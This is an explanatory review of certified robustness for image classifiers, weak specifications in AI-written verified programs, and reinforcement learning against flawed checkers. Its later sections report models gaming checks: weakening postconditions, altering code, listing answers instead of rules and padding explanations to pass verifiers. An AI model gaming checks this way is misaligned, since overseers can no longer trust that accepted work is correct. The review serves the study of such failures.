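The certified network does well on the standard test set because that set doesn't contain ambiguous or half-transformed digits. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost entirely black and white, so a network can rely on features that predict the digit in MNIST but have little to do with how people recognise digits. For example, Tramèr and colleagues found that the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good predictor of an 8 in MNIST, even after changes of up to 0.4 per pixel.

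They analyse the effect in a simplified task with two main features. The first is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true class. The second is +1 or −1. It is almost unrelated to the class in the real world, but suppose it matches the class 99% of the time in the cleaned-up dataset. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first but not the second.

A classifier that uses only the second feature has a certified accuracy of 99% on this dataset. But the attacker can make it wrong on every input by reversing the true class wherever the classifier was right. More test data from the same source would not expose this, because the second feature would still match the class. These errors appear only on inputs that the dataset leaves out.

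Training on rotated and shifted digits makes it harder for a network to rely on such features. In the experiments, this training increased agreement with people, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

### A distance that matches human judgement

An obvious repair is to replace pixel distance, which can be a poor measure of change in meaning, with a distance that follows meaning. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel changes many pixel values by nearly 1 but leaves the digit the same, while a few well-placed grey pixels can turn a 3 into a 5.

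Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human judgement if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. The proof goes in both directions:

1. Suppose someone has an aligned distance. They keep one example of each digit and classify any new image by finding the nearest example. The example from the image's own class is closer than all the others, by definition, so the answer is always right.
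2. Suppose instead that someone has a perfect classifier. They set the distance between two images to 0 if the classifier puts them in the same class and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

An aligned distance and a perfect classifier can therefore each be turned into the other with almost no extra work. Anyone who could write down an aligned distance to certify a digit classifier would already have a perfect digit classifier and wouldn't need the one being certified.

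The same reasoning applies to any concept that people recognise by judgement. A formula that separated harmful from harmless text exactly as people do would be a perfect harm detector, so writing it can't be easier than building one. This makes precise the complaint that formal specifications move the problem rather than solve it. The reasoning doesn't apply to concepts that are formal to begin with, such as sorting.

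The lemma leaves two ways to make specifications useful. First, the system's task may be harder than the one the specification covers. A perfect harm detector would be hard to build, but it could check a system that writes medical advice, because recognising harmless advice is only part of writing good advice. Second, designers can use a conservative specification, with an ε so small that no change within it would make a person read a different digit.

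### Large certificates for wrong labels

The altered digits belong to a new class, but the network keeps its original answer. A network can also give a wrong answer with a large certificate when the true class has not changed. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) showed that an attacker can produce images that cause this failure. In one case, a picture that still looked like a black swan received the label "hook", with a certificate that no nearby image would get a different label.

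These "spoofed" certificates can be larger than genuine ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the researchers tested a classifier that votes over noisy copies of each image, at four noise levels. At every level, the average certified distance was larger for the mislabelled images than for unaltered ones (0.65 against 0.47 at one level). On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this was true only at the lowest of three noise levels, and by a small margin (0.31 against 0.30). At the highest level, the average was 0.64 for mislabelled images and 1.04 for unaltered ones.

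All these certificates are valid. Each manipulated image is further from the original than the certified distance, so the original can have a different label without contradicting the certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues acknowledge this and warn only against treating a certificate as a sign that the label is correct.

### A certifier that accepted fragile networks

The altered digits and the spoofed certificates both involve correct proofs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found a checker error, meaning that the certifying program itself was wrong. The program was the reference implementation of a well-known certifier by Leino and others, which uses Lipschitz constants.

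The program contained a bug that made it calculate Lipschitz constants far too small for some networks. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no special robustness and rescaled its weights without meaningfully changing its true constants. The program then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust up to a Euclidean distance of 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified, so the true figure was at most about 13%. Someone could publish a network altered in this way, and the program would overstate its robustness.

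The program had two more flaws. It certified, at any distance, any output in which all the classes had equal scores, even though the slightest change to the input could alter the predicted class. Rounding errors also led it to calculate a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 for networks with very small weights, which would mean that the output never changes.

The method for estimating the constants approaches each true value from below, so stopping early gives an estimate that is too low. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that the certified distance is the gap between scores divided by a multiple of this constant, so an estimate that is too low makes the distance too large.

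Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny, the language used in the example of the program that always returns 0, and proved that it certifies an output only if that output is robust. They replaced rounded numbers with exact fractions and computed the constants with a method that approaches them from above. They acknowledge that some rounding issues remain, but the proof rules out all three flaws. The proof could not have prevented the errors on altered digits, because its specification also defines robustness by pixel distance.

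### Security and stability

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that researchers present certificates in a misleading way. The certified distance is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image that the network puts in another class, but papers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already altered the image, the nearest image in another class may be one that the network classifies correctly. Both clean and manipulated images can have certificates, so a person who receives a label and a certificate can't tell whether the image was manipulated.

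Cullen and colleagues also note that a certificate for small pixel changes is unlikely to cover rotations or shifts. An attacker who can see certificates learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access. They worry that a company with a "guaranteed" model may neglect other protection, and warn that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security".

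Brau and colleagues in effect defend certification by pointing out that a certificate establishes only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mislabels an image, the certificate guarantees that it gives nearby images the same wrong label. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true class when the network is in use, and they say no current approach comes close to this. They therefore recommend measuring the share of test images that are both correctly classified and stable, so that a wrong label with a large certificate doesn't count as a success.

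This is a good reply to the complaint about spoofed certificates, since failing to prove something outside a theorem's statement is not a flaw in the theorem. Certificates also remain useful. An engineer who knows that a camera's noise stays within the certified distance and that the network classifies the clean image correctly can conclude that the network will give the noisy image the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant in such cases. Their claim that certificates may do more harm than good depends on how users interpret certificates, which they say researchers still need to study.

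The reply doesn't address the altered digits. Under the recommended measure, an image counts as a success if the network labels the original correctly and its label never changes within the distance. A network therefore scores higher if it still outputs "3" after the image has become a 5. The measure relies on the same unstated assumption as the certificate, that every image within the distance has the same meaning as the original. Researchers need people to look at the altered images to check this.

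### From digits to larger models

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had trained networks to resist large changes. They expected the same conflict to affect other tasks once strongly robust networks existed for them. To illustrate this, they replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, then compared the result with the original photograph plus random noise of equal Euclidean size. People barely notice the noise but easily see the pineapple, so any network that ignores every change of that size will misclassify the pineapple image.

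Certificates for colour photographs are still far smaller than those for digits. In one example from Brau and colleagues, a network's prediction for a CIFAR-10 image is guaranteed not to change within a Euclidean distance of about 0.24. Spread evenly over the image's 3,072 colour values, a change of that size moves each value by about one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Changes this small would hardly ever make a person read the image differently, so errors of the kind found on digits are unlikely within the certified region. But as Cullen and colleagues point out, certificates this small often fail to cover all the changes that people can't see. Researchers are trying to enlarge them, but larger certified regions are more likely to include images of another class.

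Nobody can give a single distance at which this begins. Many researchers assume that changes of up to 8 steps per colour value never alter what a person sees. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) challenges this with examples from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, including a house that turns into a road. These examples show the assumption can fail, but not how often.

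Large language models are further from such certificates than image classifiers are. Most are transformers, whose standard attention layers have no fixed Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of other image networks. They do describe certificates for text classifiers, where distance is the number of edits. Edits are an even cruder proxy for meaning than pixel changes. Changing one letter turns "the treatment is now working" into "the treatment is not working", and a classifier with a certificate for a single edit would have to give both sentences the same label.

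Work on larger image models has mostly studied networks that are trained to resist small changes but have no certificates. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for large changes that leave a network's response the same. The changes that didn't affect a robustly trained network's response were partly specific to that network, and people didn't always recognise the resulting images. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether resistance to small changes carries over to large changes of this type.

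Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison with people in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of up to 4 steps per colour value, and generated 1,008 images on which two of the classifiers strongly disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two classes, giving ten judgements per image. The classifiers agreed with individual people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

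The average had to be 50%, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and each person had to side with one of them. The informative result is that no classifier did clearly better than the others. According to a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier that matched human judgement could have reached about 86%.

A test of 17 other robust classifiers avoids this complication because the researchers hadn't used them to create the images. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also found no sign that the more robust of the 17 agreed with people more often.

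These images were not small alterations of existing photographs, so the results concern the networks' behavior outside the certified region, whereas the digit experiments showed errors inside it. Training a network to be insensitive to small pixel changes does not determine where its boundary between lions and golden retrievers will fall, and in this study the boundary was often not where people would put it.

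## Experiments on AI-written verified programs

Formal certificates suit programs better than images, because a postcondition can often define the right output exactly. For example, two lines of logic define a correctly sorted list. Language models now write many of these specifications, and researchers have started to measure how often the specifications match the task.

### How Dafny and Verus check a program

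Programmers using Dafny or Verus (a verifier for Rust) write preconditions after the keyword "requires" and postconditions after "ensures". The tool turns the program and these conditions into logical formulas, called proof obligations, and passes them to a solver such as Z3, which tries to prove each one.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use the example of a method that searches an array for a number x and returns a position i. It has three postconditions:

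1. i lies between 0 and the length of the array.
2. If i is less than the length, the element at position i is x.
3. No element before position i is x.

Positions start at 0, so returning the length means x isn't in the array. The code starts at position 0 and moves forward one step at a time until it finds x or reaches the end. The number of steps isn't fixed in advance, so the programmer gives the solver a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first step and after every step. Here the invariant is that i is within range and no element before i is x.

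The invariant is true at the start because nothing comes before position 0. At each step, the code either finds x and returns, or finds a different number and moves on, which keeps the invariant true. If the loop reaches the end, i equals the length and x is not in the array. All three postconditions hold in both cases.

The solver must also prove that the loop ends and that the code never reads outside the array. Dafny requires these proofs even for a method with no postcondition, so "verified" may mean only that a program will finish without an out-of-bounds read.

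Leaving out one condition can make the proof nearly worthless. Without the third postcondition, a method could report every number as missing by always returning the length of the array. It would still pass, because the second condition applies only when i is less than the length.

### One author for the code and the specification

If an engineer writes the specification and a model writes the code, a successful proof shows that two independent interpretations of the task agree, but if the model writes both, the proof shows only that the model's code and specification are consistent. Suppose the task asks for the first occurrence of x and the model overlooks the word "first". It may write code that can return any occurrence and a specification that allows this, and the proof will still be valid.

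The model also gains new ways to pass, of which Ma and colleagues list three: weakening a postcondition until it is trivially true, strengthening a precondition until it excludes the difficult inputs, and inserting an assumption that the solver accepts without proof. Their system prevents the model from changing the specification by fixing it in advance and penalising any program that comes back with a different one. Someone still has to write the right specification first.

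*Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that two computer scientists need about 220 hours to write specifications for 50 entry-level programs. The paper proposes formalising the request and the code separately, then proving that the two specifications are equivalent. This check would catch an error in only one specification, but not the same misreading in both.

Weak specifications can also accumulate without any attempt to cheat. Stronger postconditions are usually harder to prove, so a pipeline that keeps whatever passes verification tends to keep weaker ones.

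### Proofs without postconditions

Vempaty and colleagues reproduced a pipeline published by Li and others that uses Dafny as an intermediate step. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a Dafny program for a short task, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. The researchers ran the pipeline ten times on every problem in three benchmarks. They checked whether the programs that Dafny accepted had postconditions, and whether any postcondition referred to a definition in a separate specification, such as a definition of the maximum of a list.

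| Benchmark | Samples | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted samples with any postcondition | Accepted samples with a postcondition that names a separate specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.9% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted samples had no postcondition. Their proofs covered properties such as termination and array bounds, but established nothing general about the program's output.

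The prompt probably explains much of this. It includes an example program with no postcondition, only a list of expected results for particular inputs. Dafny assumes these expectations during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model reproduced the format it was shown. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the habit of reporting a single acceptance rate, not the pipeline. They acknowledge that they haven't separated the prompt's effect from the model's.

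The 1.9% figure is harder to interpret than the 94.7%. A postcondition written directly into the method, such as "the result is twice the input", can be good without naming a definition elsewhere. A postcondition can also name a definition that is always true. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a missing reference doesn't prove a proof is empty, so up to 5.3% of the accepted HumanEval samples may have had a meaningful postcondition.

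Most of the programs still worked, with 92.6% of all HumanEval samples passing the benchmark's tests. The certificates explain little of this success, since most of them would have been just as valid for a program that returned the wrong answer. Samples with a postcondition passed less often than samples without one (80.2% against 94.2%), but the model decided when to write a postcondition and may have done so more often on harder problems.

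Passing the tests is also only a proxy for being correct. HumanEval+ adds more tests to the same problems, and the pass rate with them included was 77.4%. So at least 249 of the 1,640 programs passed the original tests but failed one or more of the added ones.

### Verified programs that fail hidden tests

Vempaty and colleagues also built their own pipeline, VCG, which accepts a component only if it has a postcondition that names a separate specification. Different agents, all using Claude Opus 4.7, plan the program, write the specifications, write the code and repair the proofs. The researchers tested VCG on two sets of short Rust tasks and counted a sample as fully verified if every component had an accepted proof of such a postcondition.

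On the first set, MBPP-Rust, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts were fully verified, and 124 of those (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the second, part of the VeriContest benchmark, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts were fully verified, and 229 of those (14.82%) failed.

These failures could have come from a faulty specification, an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, a bug in the code that connects a program to its tests, or wrong expected answers. Vempaty and colleagues don't estimate how many failures each cause accounts for.

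Hidden tests can't reveal a faulty specification if the program happens to be right, so the researchers applied stricter checks to the 1,316 VeriContest samples that were fully verified and had passed the tests. One check turns the postcondition into a runnable program and tries it on correct and incorrect outputs. Only 535 samples passed every check, about 35% of the 1,545 that were fully verified. About 15% had failed the hidden tests, and about half passed them but failed a further check. The programs in this last group probably do what the tasks require, but their certificates don't prove it.

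The paper is an unrefereed preprint, tests models from only one family, and evaluates a pipeline that the researchers built themselves. Two other preprints, from groups using different tasks and tools, also found that many accepted or plausible specifications were too weak.

### Specifications for existing code

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) gave models finished Java methods and asked them to write specifications in JML, a notation for preconditions and postconditions in Java. They took 11 prompts from three earlier projects and tried each with six models, from CodeLlama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 782 methods. They also ran two older tools that don't use language models. They gave every class and method the same neutral name so that a model couldn't guess what the code did from a name such as "BinarySearch".

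The verifier, OpenJML, accepted 14,936 specifications. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and in 5.6% the model had changed the code. With one combination of prompt and model, all 255 accepted outputs on one benchmark were the original programs with no specification added.

For each method, Misu and colleagues took five correct pairs of inputs and outputs and used the verifier to check whether the specification allowed them. They then altered the outputs, for example by adding 1 to a number, and checked whether the specification ruled out the altered versions. They counted a specification as adequate if it allowed at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and ruled out at least three-quarters of the altered ones. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications were adequate. Even among those with a postcondition and unchanged code, only about half were adequate.

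One accepted specification was for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character alone. Its postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter becomes some uppercase letter, so it would allow the method to turn "b" into "Q". Its precondition also excludes inputs such as "+", which the method handles correctly. The verifier reported no error in either condition, although a correct specification would need a stronger postcondition and a weaker precondition.

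The 35.6% figure is approximate. Two PhD students rated 100 of the specifications without seeing the scores, and their agreed judgement matched the automatic judgement on 67. The counts of missing postconditions and changed code don't depend on those scores.

Several of the six models are also old, so a second experiment with newer agents is more informative. It used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, and Misu and colleagues' agent VeriAct, also with GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent wrote specifications for 120 methods from each of two benchmarks, with up to ten tool calls per method. In one condition, the agent could consult only the verifier. In the other, it could also see scores showing whether its preconditions and postconditions were too weak or too strong. The researchers calculated the final results from inputs and outputs that no agent had seen.

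| Agent and benchmark | Verified, verifier only | Verified, with scores | Adequate, verifier only | Adequate, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, SpecGenBench | 86% | 74% | 52% | 62% |
| Codex, SpecGenBench | 88% | 88% | 60% | 75% |
| VeriAct, SpecGenBench | 90% | 88% | 57% | 63% |
| Claude Code, FormalBench | 68% | 45% | 23% | 28% |
| Codex, FormalBench | 74% | 69% | 25% | 41% |
| VeriAct, FormalBench | 87% | 68% | 25% | 28% |

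Guided only by the verifier, VeriAct produced specifications that the verifier accepted for 87% of the FormalBench methods, but adequate specifications for only 25%. The gap clearly persisted with newer models. Access to the scores raised the share of adequate specifications in all six comparisons, but the gain was statistically significant in only three, and each agent attempted each task once.

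The verified share fell in five of the six comparisons. Misu and colleagues explain that stronger postconditions are harder to prove within ten tool calls. A developer who compared agents by acceptance rate alone would therefore often choose the version that writes weaker specifications.

### From an informal request to a specification

A model can write a specification much more easily when it has finished code, because it can describe what the code does, but the specification may then describe the code's bugs too. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no code. Each of its 581 tasks is an informal problem statement from Codeforces, a programming competition site, for which the agent must write a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. The agent has a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem and can try its draft on three sample tests.

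The hidden tests come from the site's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that competitors wrote to break one another's programs. An average problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs. The specification must accept every valid input and correct output and reject all the others.

Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1%. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Many of the open models' specifications didn't compile, but such failures are relatively harmless because a developer would notice them at once.

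An overly permissive specification is more dangerous. For 76.6% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should have. About a quarter of these specifications also accepted something they should have rejected. Some accepted invalid inputs, which can make correct code impossible to prove, and others accepted wrong outputs, which can let incorrect code pass.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the second fault with a search for the first 20 in the list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. The right answer is position 1, counting from 0, but a specification that only requires the position to contain a 20 also accepts position 3. In the experiments, models made similar mistakes, such as accepting pairs of numbers with a common factor when the task ruled them out.

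These errors usually occurred on problems the model could solve. The researchers looked at 187 problems that had exactly one correct output for each input, a wrong specification by GPT-5.3-Codex, and a record of the model writing ordinary code. It had solved 153 of them in Python. When the same model reviewed its specifications, it caught many of the errors but approved 49 of the 191 faulty specifications that compiled.

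These success rates may be too optimistic for real software. Competition problems are short and have definite answers, whereas a request for a business system may leave many requirements unstated. Finite tests can also miss errors in a specification, so some results counted as successes may be wrong. But GPT-5.3-Codex is older than the GPT model that Misu and colleagues used, and newer models may do better. At least one of the six models passed every test on at least 86% of the problems, so most of the tasks are feasible.

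### Under-specification and gaming

A model may write a weak specification by oversight or to get past the verifier, and the proof looks the same in both cases. The code offers some evidence about which happened. A model exploiting its own missing postconditions could have returned 0 every time, but in the pipeline that Vempaty and colleagues reproduced, 94.2% of the HumanEval samples without a postcondition passed the original tests, which suggests oversight. Specifications that came with changed code are harder to interpret. Misu and colleagues found 657 cases in which the model had altered the method body, but a model might do that to make a proof easier or to tidy the code.

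Vacuous proofs can arise without a language model. Houdini, one of the older tools in the same study, fills in templates to produce candidate conditions and removes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory ones accumulate. In 90.7% of Houdini's accepted specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input in the tests. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate in the study, 94.2% on SpecGenBench, but it produced an adequate specification for only 2% of the methods there.

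Yan and colleagues also came to doubt that an existing benchmark based on verification measured real progress. They had trained small models to write specifications for Dafny code, and initial training on examples was enough for these models to beat much larger commercial ones on the benchmark. Their own evaluation distinguishes specifications that merely verify from those that verify and are stronger than a reference specification. But AI systems wrote the reference specifications too, so a model's specification can be stronger than the reference and still leave out something the programmer wanted.

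The evidence of exploitation is clearer when training rewards a model for passing the verifier. In an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models on Dafny tasks that came with specifications. The verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. After Tan removed underspecified and vulnerable tasks, training with several attempts per problem raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks and the training method both changed, so the difference between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't show how much of the first result came from exploitation.

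Tan's models learned to produce code that satisfied weak specifications they hadn't written, without doing the intended task. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training reinforces whatever code the verifier accepts.

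## Experiments on models trained against automatic checkers

Tan's models learned from a proof tool's verdicts, but developers also use this kind of training with much simpler checkers, such as programs that compare a final answer with an answer key or run code against a set of tests. The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and most open reasoning models now depend on it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the mistakes these checkers make and how those mistakes affect training.

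### How a verdict changes a model

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close relative. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task, say eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
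4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If the checker accepts two of the eight answers, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted answer then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each rejected one about −0.6. An accepted answer that is wrong still gets about 1.7, because the algorithm uses only the checker's verdict. If the checker accepts all eight, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

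In the simplest theory, training against an automatic checker acts as a filter. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from the known result that, when training also penalises KL divergence from the starting model, the best policy preserves the relative odds of answers with the same reward. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, a wrong answer that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers the other 60%. With a very small penalty, the trained model gives the right answer 75% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 25% of the time, so both rates rise by a factor of 2.5.

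Real training can do worse than this. If acceptance rises from 40% to 60% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 25% to 60%, the reward rises but correct answers fall from 30% to 24%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that nobody can detect this from the training record alone, even if it includes every prompt, answer, verdict and weight. The record would look the same whichever of the accepted answers were correct.

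### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 logic puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if it gets every direction right. But a model can also pass by listing each train's direction ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east" and so on), without finding any rule.

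To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, left their colours and other attributes alone, and checked the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the first check but failed the second.

| Model | Trained with RLVR? | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule |
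|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumably | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumably | 83 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumably | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumably | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumably | 368 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 13 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3, three sizes | No | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 chat | Presumably not | 0 | 0–14% |

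More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the two hardest levels. GPT-5 nano used one on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. Some answers were plain lists, while others were written as rules but named one particular car from each eastbound train. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have encouraged models to conceal the exploit. But the task asked for a rule, so a model could have written its list as one simply to follow the instructions.

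None of the eight models in the group without RLVR used a shortcut, but this contrast is weak evidence that RLVR is the cause. The researchers only presumed which OpenAI models had RLVR, and the models also differ in size, age, training data and how long they reason before answering. Reasoning time clearly matters, since GPT-5 mini went from 0 shortcuts to 83 when the researchers raised its effort setting, with no change in training. Two of the three models known to have had RLVR also used no shortcuts. A closer comparison is between OLMo-3 32B, with 0 shortcuts, and OLMo-3.1 32B, with 13, because the newer model differs mainly in having had more RLVR.

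The best evidence about cause comes from an experiment in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the original check and the other using the check with renamed trains. For the copy trained with the original check, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, its score on the original check kept climbing while its score on the renamed check levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a possible 10, whereas for the other copy it stayed near zero throughout.

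So a checker with this flaw can cause a model to learn the shortcut, but this result comes from one run per checker on one kind of puzzle, and it doesn't establish why GPT-5 nano took shortcuts. The renaming check is also still a proxy. A model could pass it by listing all the attributes of each eastbound train, as long as no westbound train matched, but this would be no more general than the list of names.

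### Test suites that accept wrong programs

The train puzzles all had the same flaw, but the tests that developers use to reward code have unintended gaps, which usually differ from task to task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) asked whether training on such tests makes a model worse at programming. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the outcome measure and the threshold for success before seeing the data.

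The experiment used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 tasks for 400 steps. The reward came from the original tests in one condition and only from the extra tests in the other. The conditions were otherwise the same, and Zhang ran each with five random seeds. Zhang measured the average pass rate on 292 tasks outside the training set, using the extra tests for both conditions, and decided in advance to accept a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points.

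The models trained on the weaker tests ended only 0.20 points behind the other models, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. During training, though, their reward was 8.37 points higher. A developer who looked only at the reward would have overestimated their ability, but training on the weaker tests had done little or no measurable damage to it.

The weak tests rewarded wrong programs. Zhang audited all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests and found that 47.57% were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as an extra test that rejected correct code. The estimated share of wrong programs started at 68.84% and fell as the audit found more faults in the extra tests. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extra tests, so those programs received all the positive advantage.

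Training didn't increase the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, which was about 15% both early and late. The untrained model already made the same mistakes on the same tasks. Zhang could therefore predict how often each task would reward such programs by drawing 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checking them against both sets of tests. The predicted and actual rates had a rank correlation of 0.80. On the task that produced the most of these errors, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong by the audit were different, so the model hadn't settled on one trick. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and didn't teach new ones, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. The main patterns held in two other small models, and the share of these errors didn't grow when training continued to 800 steps.

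Despite the null result, Zhang says the experiment could not reliably detect gaps between 0.2 and 1.5 points. Both sets of models improved by only about 2 points over the starting model on the held-out tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. Zhang also makes no claim about larger models or longer training. On the 47 held-out tasks with the leakiest original tests, the models trained on the weak tests ended 1.6 points behind, but five tasks accounted for most of that gap, and the gap did not replicate cleanly in the other two models.

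### Checkers compared with an exact score

Adding tests gives a better proxy for correct code, but it is still a proxy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which the true score of every answer can be calculated. The task concerns access policies, which are rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each case has ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the destination, giving 124,416 possible cases. The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it.

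Because the policy is a program with a finite number of cases, a computer can list every minimal sufficient reason for a decision, meaning a set of features that settles the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. The true score is 2PR/(P + R), with deductions for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason, and recall, R, is the share of one such reason that the explanation covers.

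Suppose three features make up the only minimal reason, and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so the score is about 0.55. An explanation that cites only the three relevant features scores 1. A checker that tests only whether the cited features are sufficient gives both explanations the maximum score.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against checkers with different flaws for 150 steps each and recorded the true score without using it for training. Before training, the model had a true score of 0.731 on policies outside the training set.

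| Checker | Flaw | True score after training (one figure per run) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noisy reading, 5% | Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Noisy reading, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
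| Noisy reading, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Can't tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule of the real policy | 0.875, 0.840 |
| AI judge | A language model reads the citations | 0.865 |

The model exploited both the sufficiency and recall-only checkers by padding its explanations. In one sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In the other, the checker's score on the held-out policies reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

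Training against the outcome-only checker failed for a different reason. Nearly every answer stated the right decision, so all the answers in a group usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. The coarse, outdated and AI-judge checkers did little or no harm. Their scores were sometimes far from the true ones, but they usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and the advantage depends mostly on that ranking.

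Random misreading at a rate of 15% did about as much harm as the exploited checkers. That rate applied to each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading, which makes the result weaker evidence against the idea that random errors are mild. At a rate of 5%, the model still improved to 0.821.

Arunkumar and colleagues propose auditing a checker before training by measuring how often it scores the worse of two explanations higher. They report that, for the same amount of this error, checkers that score too generously do 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that score too harshly. This figure depends on an adjustment for training steps with no learning signal. The recall-only checker and the 15% noisy checker had similar error rates in the initial audit (13% and 14%) and led to similar true scores, but the adjustment makes the recall-only checker look more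 harmful because half of its training steps had no learning signal.

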